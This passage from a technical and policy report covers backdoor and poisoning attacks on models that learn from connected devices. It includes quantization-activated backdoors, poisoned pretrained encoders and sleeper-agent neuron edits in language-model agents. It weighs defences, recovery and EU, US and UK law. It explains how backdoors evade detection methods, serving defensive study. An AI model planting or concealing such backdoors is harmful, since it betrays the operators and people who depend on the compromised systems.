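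The researchers tested three network designs on three image datasets, using TensorFlow Lite, a Google toolkit for putting models on phones and small devices. Four detection methods found no backdoor in the full-precision models, but after conversion to 8 bits the attack success rate was close to 100%. Google's team confirmed that adjusting the toolkit would not fix the problem, because rounding in general causes it. Other groups report similar effects. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), attack success on CIFAR-10 rose from 9–29% at full precision to 96–100% at 4 bits, and *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) replicated that attack with more than 90% success at 8 bits.

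This attacker must control training, so the threat again comes from a supplier and not from a hijacked sensor. Ma and colleagues recommend adding a little random noise to the full-precision weights before rounding, so that some of them round differently. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a more directed change, called QVec. With W for the original weights and Q(W) for the rounded ones, the defender computes

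W′ = W − α·(Q(W) − W)

and rounds W′ instead. With α = 0.5, a weight of 0.124, which would round to 0.12, moves to 0.126 and rounds to 0.13. A weight of 0.121 moves only to 0.1215 and still rounds to 0.12. The correction therefore changes mainly the weights near a rounding boundary.

Yang and colleagues compared QVec against noise and two earlier defences, EFRAP and LAC, which change the rounding process. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, for MobileNetV2, a network designed for mobile devices, on CIFAR-10. Attack A was first developed for language models, and attack B is Qu-ANTI-zation.

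| Defence | A, 8 bits | B, 8 bits | A, 4 bits | B, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| Noise | 5.8 | 34.6 | 32.8 | 93.3 |
| EFRAP | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| LAC | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| QVec | 0.1 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 11.1 |

Noise is the easiest of these to apply but the least reliable, and it cut accuracy under attack A at 4 bits from 92.9% to 69.8%. QVec did worse than the two earlier defences in three of the four settings, although it did better in several tests on other networks. QVec's results may also be optimistic, because the published procedure takes the values of α that preserve accuracy and chooses the one with the lowest attack success rate. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate. *ReQOR* (2026), a defence for language models, rules this out by requiring the defender to fix all settings without seeing any attack results.

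The rounded model is hard to inspect directly. Ma and colleagues explain that a TensorFlow Lite file doesn't provide the gradients that trigger reconstruction needs, and that a supplier may have to check a separate version for every type of device. Pandey and Ye tried five defences on two networks with ordinary BadNets backdoors, which are active at any precision. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in both full-precision models but in neither 8-bit model, although the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time. The other four defences found nothing at any precision.

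Pandey and Ye conclude that 8-bit rounding defeats the defences, but Neural Cleanse may have failed simply because its search received no usable gradients. It reported a trigger size of exactly 27.9 for every class of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model. Their 4-bit models stored rounded weights as ordinary numbers, which keeps the gradients available, and Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in the 4-bit traffic-sign model. An operator should therefore convert rounded weights back to ordinary numbers before inspecting them. Pandey and Ye's advice to run defences before rounding makes sense for ordinary backdoors but would miss a dormant one that rounding activates, so the operator needs to check the model both before and after rounding.

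Rounding a model's weights does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), rounding several backdoored models that process both images and text either left the backdoor working or ruined the model.

### Pretrained models from suppliers

Few developers train a large model from scratch. They often take a pretrained encoder, a network that turns inputs into embeddings, and train a small classifier on top. Li, Li and colleagues expect large pretrained models to spread through IoT for uses such as predictive maintenance and health monitoring. One poisoned encoder could then affect products from many companies, even if none of them had a compromised device.

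In *BadEncoder* (2021), image classifiers built on a backdoored encoder inherited the backdoor, and Neural Cleanse gave all of them an index below 2. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove such backdoors. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an encoder whose backdoor becomes active when the buyer fine-tunes it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that a malicious trainer can convert any network into one that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method, though a buyer would notice that training had no effect.

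An attacker may not need to train anything to plant a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can be enough in a language model that acts as an agent. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company hadn't seen the technique in real attacks. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can spot the edited weights. Nobody has shown that such agents can find a backdoor from poisoned sensor data, which would be spread over many weights.

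A supplier's signature on the model file rules out later edits, but as with firmware, it does not rule out a backdoor that the supplier put in. The buyer can also ask for the training data and the full-precision weights. Alternatively, the buyer can train the same classifier on encoders from two unrelated suppliers and investigate inputs on which the two resulting classifiers disagree.

### Recovery

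An operator with good reason to suspect a backdoor can restore an earlier version of the model, retrain from scratch or try to repair the current one. Restoring is fastest if a clean checkpoint exists, but the old model will lack everything learned since, including legitimate changes in device behaviour.

Retraining is more attractive for connected devices than most of the research suggests. Researchers developed repair methods mainly for image networks, which take a lot of computation to train. A model like DÏoT's is small and needs about a day of traffic from one type of device. An operator with enough trustworthy data for pruning and fine-tuning may have nearly enough to train a new model, and a new model trained on clean data will not contain the backdoor. Retraining requires provenance records that identify the suspect data, and a clean encoder if the model uses one.

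The operator should secure or disconnect compromised devices before training a replacement model, then round the new model and test the rounded version. Compromised devices that stay connected to training can poison the replacement too, and an attacker who controls the device that runs the model can ignore or replace the new one.

Replacing a backdoored model is simple in the cloud, where one update protects every customer, but may take months on gateways and sensors. If 30% of the devices still running the old model install the new one each month, 0.7⁶, or about 12%, still have the backdoor after six months. In practice, the backdoor probably persists longer, because some devices rarely connect and others never update.

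Devices should accept only signed models and refuse older versions, or an attacker could reinstall the backdoored model. An operator who wants to return to an old model must then release it under a new version number. The operator also has to replace any local models that gateways derived from the shared one, since those models may have inherited the backdoor.

For devices that can't update, the operator can rely less on the old model. A server can recheck traffic that an outdated model classified as normal, and a router can apply fixed rules, such as allowing a camera to contact only its manufacturer's servers. Fixed rules catch fewer kinds of attack than a trained model, but a trigger can't disable them.

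## Legal duties and technical standards

Two European Union laws will require companies to provide some of these protections: the AI Act for the model and the Cyber Resilience Act for the device. The AI Act mentions data poisoning only in its rules for certain high-risk systems. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most connected products, but its list of security requirements doesn't mention poisoning.

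### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of some regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for certain listed uses, such as the safe operation of a water supply. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such a system must have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate its training data or the pretrained components used in training. The duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.

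In the article, "model poisoning" means tampering with a pretrained component. In federated learning research, it means sending malicious updates, which are neither training data nor pretrained components. A broader sentence in the article probably covers such updates, because it requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It is less clear whether that sentence covers a sensor manufacturer that is an authorised supplier, or a factory manager who releases a chemical next to an uncompromised sensor.

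The article also requires providers of systems that keep learning after they go on sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The 2020 attack on DÏoT exploited this kind of feedback loop, because each gateway retrained on traffic it had already accepted as normal. But the rule concerns bias and doesn't mention attackers, so a provider could comply without considering poisoning.

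Many models that learn from connected devices are not high-risk. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) excludes from the high-risk category systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A model that predicts when a pump needs oil is probably excluded, but one that stops the pump before it breaks apart may not be. A smart-home intrusion detection system is probably excluded too, although it is the model that a device hijacker has most reason to poison.

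The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These are the dates now in force:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers must report attacks |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk rules for listed uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: all remaining duties |
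| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk rules for regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. Even after these dates, a company can keep selling a type of system that was already on the market without meeting the high-risk rules, until it significantly changes the design. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as such a change. If it doesn't, a model could be retrained on data from devices for years without coming under Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

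### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. They must also protect data against unauthorised changes. This duty would apply to malware that rewrites a sensor's readings, but not to a false reading caused by someone warming the thermometer.

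Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. Manufacturers must also keep a machine-readable list of the main software components, which would help an operator find every device with the same compromised component. However, they don't have to give the list to users.

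A company that sells another firm's hardware under its own brand counts as the manufacturer and has all of these duties. A company that rebrands routers like ZBT's therefore could not leave their security to the original maker.

The reporting duty already applies. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The manufacturer must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. The reports go to a national response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

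Older devices will remain a weak point. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *CRA reporting obligations* that products sold before 11 December 2027 generally come under the rest of the law only if someone substantially modifies them later. The reporting duty covers them even after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them, but the flaws it reports may stay unfixed. A sensor bought in 2027 with a ten-year life could supply training data until 2037 without ever falling under the update rules.

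Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but higher-risk products such as firewalls need an independent check, according to Stanislavova's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Self-assessment offers little protection against a manufacturer like Videostrong, which Google says built the backdoor itself. Penalties may be more effective, since authorities can remove products from the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

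The European Union puts intrusion detection systems in the same class as firewalls. A smart-home intrusion detector sold as a product will therefore probably get an independent security check, even though the AI Act's poisoning rule probably doesn't apply to it. The assessor could treat poisoning as a security risk, but no requirement mentions it by name.

### Where the laws meet

A product can come under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. The AI Act treats such a product as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows that it reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. The manufacturer must therefore deal with poisoning where appropriate, as well as ordinary device security. Article 15's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness still apply.

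The Cyber Resilience Act can cover a model in the cloud only if the device needs the model to perform one of its functions and the device's manufacturer developed the model or is responsible for it. If another company collects the readings and trains its own model on them, that model is not part of the device. This could be the case for many of the arrangements described in earlier sections.

### A worked case: pressure sensors in a water supply

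Suppose a water utility buys pressure sensors from a manufacturer. A separate AI company supplies a model that shuts down pumps when the readings suggest a pipe is about to burst. The company retrains the model on the first of each month with readings from several utilities. Both products first went on sale in January 2028, and the model counts as high-risk because it is a safety component in a water supply. An attacker exploits a flaw in the sensors to alter their readings, so that the model learns to ignore a warning pattern.

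The sensor manufacturer is responsible for the device. It must fix the flaw and report the attack once it learns of it. The AI company is responsible for the model, including measures against poisoning.

The manufacturer must protect readings inside the sensor and in any cloud service that belongs to the product, and the AI company must meet the AI Act's quality criteria for training data. These duties don't make any one company responsible for a reading all the way from the sensor to the training set, so the utility and the AI company need to agree who checks the readings in between.

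The reporting rules don't guarantee that anyone will warn the AI company. Suppose the manufacturer discovers the attack on 2 March and releases a fix on 2 May. It must warn the authorities by 3 March and inform the affected users, which here means the utility. It has no duty under these rules to tell the AI company, because that company doesn't use the sensors itself. The authorities may warn the public but don't always have to. The AI company could therefore retrain on altered readings on 1 April and again on 1 May.

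The reports also do not have to state when the altered readings began. The AI company would need that date to choose a clean checkpoint or remove the right data.

A contract could close this gap. The amended EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, tools or services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The agreement could require prompt notice of any compromise, including the affected firmware versions and the likely start date. It is unclear whether this duty covers a sensor manufacturer that sells only to the utility. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model, so a small open-source encoder could come without such an agreement.

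Different rules apply if the same kind of sensor serves another purpose:

| Use of the sensor | Security of the device | Poisoning of the model | Written agreement with suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of a water supply | Cyber Resilience Act | Article 15 | Required |
| Safety of a factory machine | Cyber Resilience Act | Equivalent machinery rules, due by 2 August 2028 | Not among the duties that must carry over |
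| High-risk medical device | Medical device law | Article 15, from 2 August 2028 | Required |
| Routine maintenance | Cyber Resilience Act | Probably no specific rule | Not required |

The machinery row follows from the 2026 amendment, which moved AI in machines out of the AI Act's main rules. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, including those of Article 15, but it doesn't have to carry over the article on supplier agreements. The Cyber Resilience Act, including its 24-hour reporting duty, doesn't apply to medical devices. It does cover fitness watches that monitor health without being medical devices, and it puts them in a category with stricter checks.

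None of these companies has to run a specific test for poisoning. The sensor manufacturer must test its product's security regularly, but the law doesn't define the tests. The AI company must be able to show that its protection is appropriate, which would be hard without any testing. It can choose which attack to test against, the poisoning rate and the success rate it considers acceptable.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

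The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives US companies a common vocabulary for poisoning and its defences, but it is voluntary and sets no minimum standard. In June 2026, NIST published a draft on IoT products for federal use. Such guidance can influence manufacturers that want to sell to the government, but it doesn't oblige a private company to check its training data.

The US restrictions on foreign-made routers, also from 2026, could reduce the risk of a foreign manufacturer building in a backdoor. But a router's origin is no guide to what its firmware contains, and a domestic router can also have a flaw or a compromised management service. The restrictions also don't address what happens to data after it leaves the router.

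The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has applied to consumer devices since April 2024. Its security requirements ban shared default passwords, which blocks the method Mirai used to infect devices. Manufacturers must provide a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. They can choose that period, whereas the EU generally requires five years. The requirements do not cover model training, and they do not apply to the industrial sensors in the worked case because those are not consumer products.

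### Should testing for poisoning be mandatory?

Wulnye and colleagues argue that regulators should make resilience testing part of compliance for AI-based IoT security. The damage they measured from flipped labels is one reason to do so, but backdoors are a better one, because the AI Act requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy and a well-made backdoor barely changes it. Providers can also test for backdoors more easily than buyers because they have the weights and the training data.

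The most common objection to a testing duty is cost. The European Union notes in its amendment that most EU companies are small or medium-sized and that late standards would have made compliance much more expensive. The cost of a test is largely fixed, so small manufacturers pay more per device. If a test costs €50,000 (an invented figure), it adds €25 to each sensor for a company that sells 2,000, but 5 cents for a company that sells a million. Lawmakers have so far responded to concerns about cost by simplifying paperwork and limiting fines for smaller companies, and a new testing duty would go against that trend.

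The lack of an agreed test is a more serious problem. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, so legislators evidently considered the existing ones insufficient. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness and cybersecurity provisions. A defence that works on one dataset often fails on another, so testing it on standard images would reveal little about how well it protects a model for water pressure. If regulators fixed a list of triggers, providers could prepare for those and remain vulnerable to others.

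Standards may eventually help. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announces a standard dated 18 November 2026 and more than 30 others in preparation. The published standard gives general principles for managing a product's security from design to disposal, so it does not specify how to test a model for poisoning.

Retraining also makes certificates out of date. In the worked case, the AI company would replace a model certified in January with a new version in February. Testing every monthly version for a year would cost twelve times as much as testing one, and an attacker could still poison the next version.

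Testing the training process would make more sense. The provider could add a harmless trigger to a copy of its training data, run its usual checks and record the lowest poisoning rate at which they detect it. This doesn't require a common benchmark, and the result remains useful until the process changes. An independent assessor should choose the trigger, because a provider could pick one that is easy to find. A legal pass mark seems premature, but the test would be a reasonable requirement for high-risk systems that retrain on data from devices outside the provider's control.
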